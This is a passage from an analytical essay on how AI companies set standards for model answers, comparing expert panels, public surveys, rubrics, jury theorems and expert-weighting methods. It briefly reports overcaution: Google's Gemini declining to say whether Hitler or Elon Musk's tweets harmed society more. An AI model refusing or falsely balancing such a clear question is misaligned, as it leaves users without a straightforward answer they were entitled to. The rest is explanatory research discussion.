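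These positions conflict less than they appear to, because readers' ratings measure how an answer comes across, while NewsBench checks whether it follows experts' rules. Most readers can find an answer fair even though it leaves out an argument they have never heard, and people who dislike the facts can find an accurate answer slanted.

Hall accepts that neutrality is sometimes wrong. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more. Westwood and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing topics where the answer depends on values. They caution that perceived slant is only one measure a company might use.

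The methods have produced different results for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Respondents in Hall's 2025 update rated it the most left-leaning of the major models, while NewsBench found in May 2026 that its partisan failures leaned right by about four to one. xAI may have changed the model in between, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Post's test, a month after NewsBench, found more wholly left-leaning answers from Grok than wholly right-leaning ones. NewsBench used a wider range of prompts and counted only answers that broke its rules. To compare the judges fairly, researchers would have to show the same answers to Forum AI's experts and to a cross-section of readers.

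AI judges are not yet a cheap substitute for those readers. Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from the public's. He told Harrison that surveys this large are too expensive to run regularly, and suggested that companies could eventually train AI judges on smaller surveys.

### Public input on a model's rules

People can help write the rules as well as judge the answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers selected statements with wide support, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training.

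Researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias than the second on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), an essay comparing AI training with law, takes these results as a sign that more democratic training is possible. The results show that public input need not make a model worse, but they don't show that the model did what the public asked. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, points out that nobody had tested how closely a model follows any particular principle. The model trained with public input was an experiment, but Anthropic later added one principle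 drawn from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed a more international group of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They never read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

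That figure probably overstates support for the rules themselves. The model had already been trained on people's preferences, so where the Spec was vague, it may have ranked answers as people generally would. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model read the Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had a reasoning model propose rule changes and test whether they improved agreement with the participants. A researcher also read the responses and drafted changes by hand, and noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept, without asking the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

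OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes some of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted material tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it intended to allow this eventually but needed to do more work to make it safe.

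OpenAI's well-being council later reportedly opposed adult mode, but it had considered a different question from the participants. Participants compared answers to individual prompts without having to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence, as OpenAI acknowledges. The council considered a planned product and predicted both problems. The participants' choices show that many people would accept erotic content in principle, but not whether they would still accept it after hearing the council's warnings.

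### Rubrics written by the public

In the successor project *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues turned material from the same participants into rubrics like those physicians wrote for HealthBench. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant criteria, leaving about 15,000 across 986 prompts.

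They released a full set, contradictions included, and a core set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In the full set, each criterion that an answer meets contributes:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the number of raters gives widely rated criteria only a little more weight. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated at 10 (10 × 1). Since nobody else saw the criteria that participants added, one person with a strong opinion could count as much as 16 with a moderate one.

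To check the rubrics, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs of answers, so they predicted average opinion fairly well but individual preferences poorly.

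The researchers used these rubrics to compare existing models, and warned that training for a high score could encourage long, checklist-like answers. OpenAI did not report training a model on the rubrics.

### Laypeople and professional fact-checkers

The studies of slant and model behaviour mostly measured preferences, so they could not show whether laypeople judge facts well. Jennifer Allen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), using 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated the articles' accuracy from their headlines and opening sentences.

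The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. These averages correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. The average correlation between fact-checkers was 0.62, and all three put an article in the same category only about half the time.

This comparison slightly favours the laypeople, because an average of three fact-checkers is more reliable than any one of them. If each pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, a fourth of similar skill should correlate with the average of the other three at 0.62 ÷ √((1 + 2 × 0.62) ÷ 3), or about 0.72. A group of laypeople that correlates with that average at 0.62 would therefore be somewhat worse than a fourth fact-checker. That result would still be impressive for people who had done no research, and they would cost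 much less.

Untrained raters may find headlines easier to judge than a chatbot's answers. An absurd story often has an absurd headline, but nothing about Gemini's false figure for insurance premiums in Arkansas would have alerted a reader who did not look it up. The difficulty of noticing such errors is the strongest part of Forum AI's case against untrained raters.

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, gives laypeople time to look things up. Volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and cite sources, and other volunteers rate the notes. Matthew Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines for the medical journal *JAMA* and found about 97% accurate. Laypeople can evidently handle a technical subject when they can consult sources and others check their work.

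Some of those sources are professional fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Borenstein, Warren and colleagues found that notes cited fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Notes about wider misinformation campaigns were especially likely to cite them. A company that replaced its experts with volunteers might therefore still depend on experts elsewhere.

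### Which news outlets deserve trust

People's politics affect their views of which outlets are credible much more than their views of which way outlets lean. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared public surveys with expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check for 27 American and 20 German outlets. The table shows how closely some of the groups matched the experts, where 1 means they put the outlets in the same order and 0 means no relationship:

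| Group | Political lean | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| American Democrats | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| American independents | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| American Republicans | 0.75 | −0.47 |
| Germans who agree with mainstream media | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Germans who reject mainstream media | 0.89 | −0.08 |

Republicans tended to trust the outlets that the experts rated as less factual, though the result was not statistically significant with so few outlets. The American public as a whole still matched the experts at 0.70. An average can look like agreement with experts even when one large group tends to disagree with them.

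These figures cannot show who was right, because the website's ratings are one organisation's judgments, and the surveys asked about trust or quality while the experts rated factual reporting.

Three language models' credibility ratings of American outlets correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.80 to 0.84, but with Democrats' at only 0.36 to 0.44 and with Republicans' not at all. Two of the models cited the expert website when explaining some ratings, so they may have partly reproduced the site's ratings. Still, a company that used such a model to judge sources would be adopting a standard close to these experts', even if it had never hired a panel.

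### Majorities, minorities and other countries

A public standard can be unfair to people who disagree with the majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises this objection to Anthropic's experiment. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites research showing that models of individual raters can help recover minority views lost in a majority vote.

One prompt in CoVal came from a parent who wanted help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay" but did not say what those beliefs were. One criterion in the core rubric for this prompt required the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, while another required it not to express personal opinions. If the parent were religious and believed otherwise, the rubric would reward an answer for contradicting them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge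 that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

Both Anthropic's experiment and Community Notes tried to limit the power of majorities by looking for agreement across groups. Suppose 80 raters belong to one group and 20 to another, and they vote on two proposals:

| | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Overall support | Product of the two groups' support |
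|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 27% |
| Proposal B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 49% |

A simple vote favours statement A, but Huang and colleagues ranked statements by a measure based on the product of the two groups' support. This favours statement B, because low support in either group pulls the result down. Community Notes would also favour B, because its statistical model separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to raters with a particular viewpoint.

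The drawback is that contested proposals often fail. An analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90% of Community Notes never appeared publicly. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to respond somehow, even if only by setting out the disagreement. These methods also protect only the groups that the software can detect, so they would not help a minority scattered evenly across both groups.

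Surveying a single country has a similar weakness, and Westwood and colleagues and Huang and colleagues asked only Americans. In the United States, an answer in favour of government-funded health insurance for everyone sounds left-wing, but many conservatives in Britain and Canada support such systems. Companies could repeat the surveys elsewhere and give different countries different defaults, and OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults. That would still leave differences within each country. OpenAI's requirement that participants read English also excluded many of the people whose views were most likely to differ.

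### Which questions suit the public

Readers were most useful for judging how political answers come across. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on which way the answers slanted, and a survey measures these perceptions directly, while a panel of former officials would have to guess at them. For claims that need research, professionals were the safer choice, although laypeople did surprisingly well on headlines and published notes. Where fact-checkers agree with one another on only half of the articles, adding a balanced group of laypeople may reduce accuracy only slightly.

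The public could report its own preferences about acceptable risk, but OpenAI's participants did so without hearing what might go wrong. A better study of adult mode would have given participants the council's predictions before asking whether OpenAI should go ahead.

The same approach could work for the chest pain question, with doctors estimating the risk and patients saying how much they would accept. None of these public studies tested that division of labour for medical or financial advice.

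## Which errors a larger or more varied panel can correct

A company that doubts its panel's judgment can hire more experts, or experts of a different kind. Whether that helps depends on how the panel went wrong, and on details that companies often leave out of their public accounts. This table compares the panels behind the four AI cases:

| Panel | Chosen by | Size and region | Payment | Question | If members disagreed | Binding on the company? |
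|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsBench | Forum AI | Network of 500+; graders' names and countries undisclosed | Some paid, some with equity, some neither | Is the answer accurate, neutral and well sourced? | A senior expert decided; a larger group took the hardest cases | Sets Forum AI's scores, but does not bind the chatbots' makers |
| HealthBench | OpenAI | 262 physicians, 60 countries | Paid; rates undisclosed | What should an answer contain, and does this one? | OpenAI released the separate grades | No |
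| ChatGPT crisis answers | OpenAI | 170+ clinicians from a 60-country network | Paid; rates undisclosed | Is the answer desirable? | Undisclosed | No |
| Well-being council | OpenAI | 8 members, later 6 | Undisclosed | What should OpenAI do about well-being? | Undisclosed | No |
| Bridgewater's model | Bridgewater | Undisclosed | Own staff | Does this document matter to us? | Undisclosed | The experts' firm was also the user |
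| ChatGPT finance answers | OpenAI | 50+ professionals; region undisclosed | Undisclosed | How good is the answer? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

In every case, the organisation that wanted the standard chose the people who set it. The reported panel sizes can also mislead, because few people judged any one answer. In HealthBench, each verdict usually came from two of the 262 physicians on the panel.

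### What averaging removes

When several experts estimate a number, such as the chance that a patient's chest pain comes from the heart, a company can average their estimates. The error that remains is, on average:

expected squared error = b² + s² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

Here *b* is the shared bias, which pushes all the estimates the same way across questions, *s* is the spread of individual errors around that bias, and *n* is the number of experts. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. For example, doctors who have read the same misleading article about a symptom will tend to make similar errors about patients who have it.

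Suppose doctors overestimate the risk by 2 percentage points on average, their individual errors have a spread of 3 points, and the correlation is 0.3. These values are invented, but they show how the parts of the formula compare:

| Panel | Expected squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 13.0 | 3.6 points |
| Eight doctors | 7.5 | 2.7 points |
| 170 doctors | 6.7 | 2.6 points |
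| Eight doctors, correlation cut to 0.1 | 5.9 | 2.4 points |
| Eight doctors, shared bias halved | 4.5 | 2.1 points |

The first seven extra doctors remove about a quarter of the typical error, and the next 162 remove almost none. Halving the shared bias of an eight-member panel reduces the error more than adding any number of similar doctors.

A panel of n experts with a correlation of r cancels individual errors as well as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) fully independent experts would. With a correlation of 0.3, eight experts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones and 170 to about 3.3. No panel with that correlation, however large, can be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.33. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be 10, and 170 experts would be equivalent to about 9.5.

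The correlation between experts' errors is unknown for all of these companies' panels. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, because experts who agree may all be right. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, mention earlier work on technical panels in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. A value of 0.3 may therefore be too high for some fields.

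The way a company recruits can raise the correlation between its panelists' errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists influences that make people err together even if they never speak to each other, including shared evidence, shared concepts and shared methods. Doctors from one medical school learned from the same teachers, colleagues at one hospital see similar patients, and friends pass on the same articles. A company that fills its panel through members' recommendations will probably recruit more people with these ties.

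### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many panel verdicts are votes rather than averages. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about such votes in 1785. It applies when a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If the members vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. The earlier figures for doctors who split 60 to 40 use the same arithmetic.

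A hired panel may violate each of these assumptions. Doctors who are right about most patients can still usually be wrong about a deceptive kind of case. If each doctor is right about such cases 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine doctors is right about 27% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 doctors about 2% of the time.

The assumption of independence fails when panel members share the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in many expert panels. They prove that as such a panel grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the published research on a symptom supports the correct answer 90% of the time, and each doctor interprets it correctly 70% of the time. One doctor will be right 66% of the time and a majority of nine about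 82%, but no panel can do better than 90%. When the research is misleading, a single doctor has a 30% chance of being right by misreading it, while a majority of nine has only a 10% chance.

Unequal skill can make a larger panel worse. If a company adds two people who are right 60% of the time to one who is right 90% of the time, the majority will be right only 79% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem also assumes that one option is correct, which is doubtful for a question like whether an answer about voter ID laws is neutral.

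### How the voting rule can decide the advice

Even if a panel's members all reason consistently, the way a company combines their votes can determine the result. Suppose three doctors agree that a user with chest pain should go to hospital tonight only if the pain could come from the heart and waiting until morning would then add too much risk. They vote as follows:

| | Could it be the heart? | If so, would waiting add too much risk? | Go tonight? |
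|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Doctor 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The chatbot will say to go tonight if the company counts votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but it will say to wait if the company counts votes on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where three judges could find a defendant liable or not liable for breach of contract depending on which votes the court counted.

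Developers face the same choice with a panel. They can use a rubric to ask the experts about separate criteria, as in the first method, or have them rank whole answers, which means judging the conclusion. The same three doctors could therefore train one chatbot to send the user to hospital and another to tell them to wait.

Hiring more doctors would not help if the profession were divided in the same way. If 100 doctors held each of the three positions, 200 of the 300 would support each premise, but only 100 would support the conclusion.

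With three premises, majority votes on each one can support a conclusion that every voter rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Two of the three accept that the danger is serious, two that the measure would work and two that they could afford the sacrifice. No employee accepts all three points, so they all oppose the sacrifice even though a majority accepts each premise for it. A rubric that a panel approves one criterion at a time could similarly reward an answer that no member would give.

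List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always avoid such conflicts if it meets three modest conditions. It must accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members alike, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. To avoid the conflicts, a company has to give up one of these conditions, for example by deriving the conclusion from the votes on the premises. It could at least check whether this gives different advice from a direct vote on the conclusion, and report the cases in which it does.

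### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

A company can reduce the effect of unequal skill by giving more weight to experts who do well on a test. The most developed version of this method is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke introduced in the late 1980s. Researchers have used it on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanic eruptions. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes how the World Health Organization used it to estimate where food-borne diseases come from.

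The researchers mix two kinds of question. The answers to the target questions are unknown, while the calibration questions come from the same field and have answers that the researchers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The expert then receives two scores:

- statistical accuracy, which is high if true values fall inside and outside the expert's ranges about as often as they should
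- informativeness, which is high if the ranges are narrow

An expert's weight is the product of their scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a threshold. Experts can't get a high weight by giving enormous ranges, which are uninformative, or tiny ones that usually miss the true value.

Many experts do badly on such tests. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Reputation is a poor basis for choosing a panel. Cooke wrote in the magazine *Resources* that how well experts forecast does not correlate with their citations or status.

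Early evidence for the weights was partly circular. In an influential comparison, weighting beat a simple average in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison judged the results by the method's own formula and on the same questions used to set the weights. Later tests used some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. In these tests, weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), and in 42 of 49 by the time of the 2020 paper. The weighted ranges were narrower than those from equal weights, but slightly less statistically accurate.

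These later tests still used the method's own scores. Colson and Cooke also cite a reanalysis that compared only how close the middle estimates were to the truth, and the weighted one was closer 74% of the time.

A more basic objection is that a few questions cannot reliably rank experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The 33 studies used between 7 and 17 questions each. In reply, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers between members of the same panel. If experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels would have shown much the same pattern of scores as the real ones, but the two differed by far more than chance could explain. Some experts are therefore better than others, though a short test may not always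 identify them.

Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined ranges was close to 200, with or without weights. Across 49 studies, averaging the middle estimates led to errors about 46% larger than combining the ranges with equal weights, and about 65% larger than combining them with performance weights. These figures imply that errors were only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights.

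Weighting may also help panels of AI judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to groups of language models answering test questions. The method clearly beat a majority vote when the models differed in ability, but helped little when they were alike.

OpenAI could test physicians in this way on old chest pain cases where hospitals had established the cause. Forum AI could test its fact-checkers on claims that later evidence settled. But neither company could write calibration questions about how much risk is worth taking.

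### Recruiting for difference

Experts with different training and sources should share fewer mistakes, which lowers the correlation in the error formula. They may also have opposite biases that partly cancel. In comparisons of clinical panels, specialty affected verdicts, so it is a sensible characteristic to vary first.

A mixed panel removes shared bias only if it has the right proportion of each group. Suppose surgeons overrate an operation by 3 points on some scale and family doctors underrate it by 1. The average rating from a panel with equal numbers of each would still be 1 point too high, while a panel with three family doctors for every surgeon would have no bias. Organisers who don't already know the truth cannot know which mixture to choose, and if they split the panel evenly, they are guessing that the truth lies halfway between the two groups' views.

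Variety can make a panel's average less accurate if the experts give single figures. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined decades of expert estimates and found that extreme errors were common enough to overwhelm an average. Larger or more diverse panels produced worse averages of single estimates. When experts gave probabilities instead, larger and more diverse panels were more statistically accurate. A company that wants to benefit from a varied panel should therefore ask its members how sure they are.

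The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that varied groups have the most to gain from discussion, because each member can bring evidence the others lack. But afterwards everyone relies on more of the same evidence, so their errors may become more alike. The RAND/UCLA method handles this well by collecting private ratings before and after the meeting. An AI company that did the same could see whether members had learned something or just followed the most confident speaker.

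### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also preserve experts' differences instead of averaging them out. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how each rater would judge a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system picks matching raters, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

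They tested it on judgments of whether online comments were toxic, using data from 17,280 raters. Eighteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's implicit jury and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones, and this changed 14% of the verdicts. The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that learned only the combined rating.

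Combined ratings can also make a model look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity model scored 0.95 out of 1 against majority labels, but 0.73 once the test accounted for people outside the majority.

The system makes the choice of jury visible and easy to change, but somebody still has to make it. The 14% figure measures how much that choice changed the verdicts, not whether the new ones were better. *Choose the Right Annotators*, a summary of the research, adds that changing the mix of raters cannot remove a bias that people in every group share. The jurors' votes are also predictions, and a person might have voted differently.

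*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) and CoVal's full set of rubrics (2026) apply similar ideas to chatbots. Since OpenAI has released individual physicians' grades, researchers could try predicting each physician's verdict in HealthBench. A chatbot could then tell a user with chest pain that most of the panel would go to hospital tonight but a sizeable minority would wait. That would be more informative than the majority's advice alone, as long as nobody assumed that the whole profession was split the same way.

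### Checking experts against outcomes

Outcomes can reveal a bias that all of a panel's members share, but records of outcomes can also mislead. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites research on American health programmes that used the cost of a patient's care to measure the patient's need for it. Black patients' care had often cost less than that of equally ill white patients, so an algorithm trained on costs could prioritise healthier white patients over them.

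De-Arteaga and colleagues combined experts' decisions with recorded outcomes. They trained a model on experts' past decisions and looked for cases where it predicted the decision with at least 95% confidence. They then checked that this confidence did not depend on the habits of one or two experts. They treated the experts' decision as correct in the cases that passed and used the recorded outcome in the rest.

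One test of this approach used 46,544 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's existing algorithm predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, but the staff who answered calls were looking for any serious risk. The combined model was better at picking out cases in which investigators later confirmed the allegation or offered the family help. It predicted foster care about as well as a model trained on that outcome alone.

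In simulations based on emergency patients, De-Arteaga and colleagues could also decide what the truth was. The table shows how well each model identified patients who needed priority, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Experts only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable on some patients, random on others | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| All wrongly turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
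| All turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method worked despite a strong shared bias as long as the experts sometimes departed from it. When they never did, the method wrongly counted their unanimity as a sign of knowledge and did much worse than using outcomes alone. That case is deliberately extreme, but a company that fears shared bias should check some of its panel's unanimous verdicts against outcomes too.

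The outcomes of chatbot advice may be hard to collect. If a chatbot tells users with chest pain to stay at home, many will never have the tests that would show whether the advice was right. OpenAI would need follow-up records, or old hospital cases in which patients were tested regardless of what their first doctor thought.

### Questions that no outcome can settle

Weighting experts by accuracy and checking their answers against outcomes both fail when no later event can show who was right. There are no calibration questions for testing experts on neutrality, for example. The error formula can't be used either, because shared bias is defined as a distance from the correct answer.

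A company can avoid this problem by defining the correct answer in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems do not require moral truths that exist independently of people. A standard that society has already settled on would be enough, provided the vote does not create it. Forum AI could, for example, define a neutral answer as one that both Democratic and Republican readers rate as unslanted, then test which experts predict those ratings best. The test would not show that readers' ratings are the right definition of neutrality.

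For value judgments, recruiting a more varied panel is still useful because it changes whose values count, and preserving the panel's disagreements is useful because it shows users that people's values differ. But neither corrects errors in these cases. A larger panel drawn from the same pool would only measure that pool's preferences more precisely.

Many questions mix facts and values, so a remedy that works for one part can distort the other. Suppose a company finds that one doctor predicts heart attacks unusually well and triples the weight of that doctor's votes on whether users should go to hospital tonight. The chatbot's estimates of the danger would probably improve, but the doctor's attitude to risk would also count three times. To avoid this, the company would have to ask for the estimate of danger separately and apply the extra weight only to that.

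## Whether expertise entitles a panel to set the standard

Suppose a company could find the doctors who predict heart attacks best and hire them all. It would still need a reason why those doctors, or the company itself, should decide what millions of people hear about chest pain. The usual reason is that they know more. The full argument has three premises:

1. Some people know more than others about the question.
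2. The panel consists of such people.
3. Knowing more entitles them, or the company that hired them, to set the default answer for everyone else.

Tests of accuracy can support the first two premises, but not the third.

### What experts know and how they weigh mistakes

Experts do not know more than novices about everything in their field. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that the two groups have much the same biases. That claim fits some political forecasts but is too sweeping for medicine, where later trials supported the 1984 panel on neck-artery surgery in every case they could test.

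However much experts know, they need values to reach a conclusion. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people would want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

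The chest pain question shows how this works. In a simple model, a patient should go to hospital tonight if:

chance of a heart attack > N ÷ (N + M)

A doctor who considers waiting at home during a heart attack 99 times as bad as a needless night in hospital would send in anyone whose risk of a heart attack is above 1%. A doctor who considers it 19 times as bad would set the limit at 5%. The two would give opposite advice to a patient with a 3% risk, even if they agreed on that figure. Both would send in a patient with a 30% risk and reassure one with a 0.1% risk, so medical knowledge is enough to settle many cases. But a company that recorded only "go" or "wait" would train its model on the doctors' values along with their knowledge.

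Critics such as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should leave this weighing to the people who use their results. On that view, a doctor could report a 3% risk and let the patient decide. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a 3% risk has already accepted the hypothesis that the risk is 3%, which could also be wrong. His answer is weaker than his original argument, because a figure with an honest margin of error still leaves patients far more of the decision than an instruction to wait.

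Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument had faults but defends its conclusion for people who advise others. Advisers have to put their results in a form that somebody can use, and Steele argues that they cannot do this without value judgments. A chatbot is in much the same position, because a frightened user deciding whether to go to hospital may act differently on "3%" than on "low risk".

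Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extends the argument to choices scientists make long before they announce a result. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter test of statistical significance gives fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. On this account, values affect how much support a hypothesis needs, but not whether the evidence supports it.

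Panels make similar choices when they adopt grading rules. Forum AI's fact-checkers had to pass ambiguous claims, which made them less likely to mark accurate claims as errors but let more errors through. Readers who see only the published error rate cannot tell what it would have been under a stricter rule.

A detailed rubric does not remove these differences. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts who scored business ideas on six dimensions, with a written description of every score, still applied different unstated assumptions and thresholds.

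Accuracy scores can hide the same kind of difference between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of false medical advice, found that models with similar surface performance differed in how often they used risky language, such as unsupported instructions about treatment. The study detected this language by matching text patterns, which can miss subtle dangers. Even a perfect count of each kind of error would not show a company which kind to work hardest to avoid.

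### Asking for facts or asking for a judgment

A company might try to keep values out of the standard by asking its experts only for facts and applying a rule afterwards. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach and found that it produced harsher judgments than asking people directly whether something broke the rule.

The researchers wrote four rules, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features. The building, for example, did not allow dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive. One group of participants, who did not see the rule, said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people from each group labelled each of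 the 2,000 items for each rule.

The two methods should logically agree, but the descriptions from people who only described features yielded more violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the items and on about 63% of the contentious ones. Telling the people who described features about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap.

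Models trained on descriptions learned the same harshness and wrongly reported more violations than models trained on direct judgments. The loss of accuracy was about as large as when the researchers added errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits Rudner's argument. Wrongly calling a dog large is only a factual mistake, but wrongly saying it breaks the rule may harm its owner. People may therefore be less willing to say the rule was broken in close cases. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. All the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the researchers recommend repeating the work with experts.

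HealthBench's physicians did something close to the descriptive task when they recorded whether an answer met a single criterion. They might have given different verdicts if OpenAI had asked whether a patient should receive the answer. Those verdicts would not necessarily have been more lenient, because a wrong one could harm a patient who received bad advice rather than someone accused of breaking a rule.

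Later research has found similar problems with checklists for AI judges. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), splitting an overall judgment into yes-or-no questions did not reliably increase AI judges' agreement with human ratings. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.54 when it judged each answer as a whole and 0.17 when it answered separate questions. The scores were based on the share of "yes" answers, so weighting the questions by importance might close some of the gap.

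*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a related result for tasks that need a complete answer. AI judges did better when they applied a detailed rubric to the whole answer than when they checked each item separately, because the second method made large omissions harder to notice. AI judges can also work directly from a rule. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), language models judged whether someone had broken a rule, and their verdicts followed human intuitions about both the rule's wording and its purpose.

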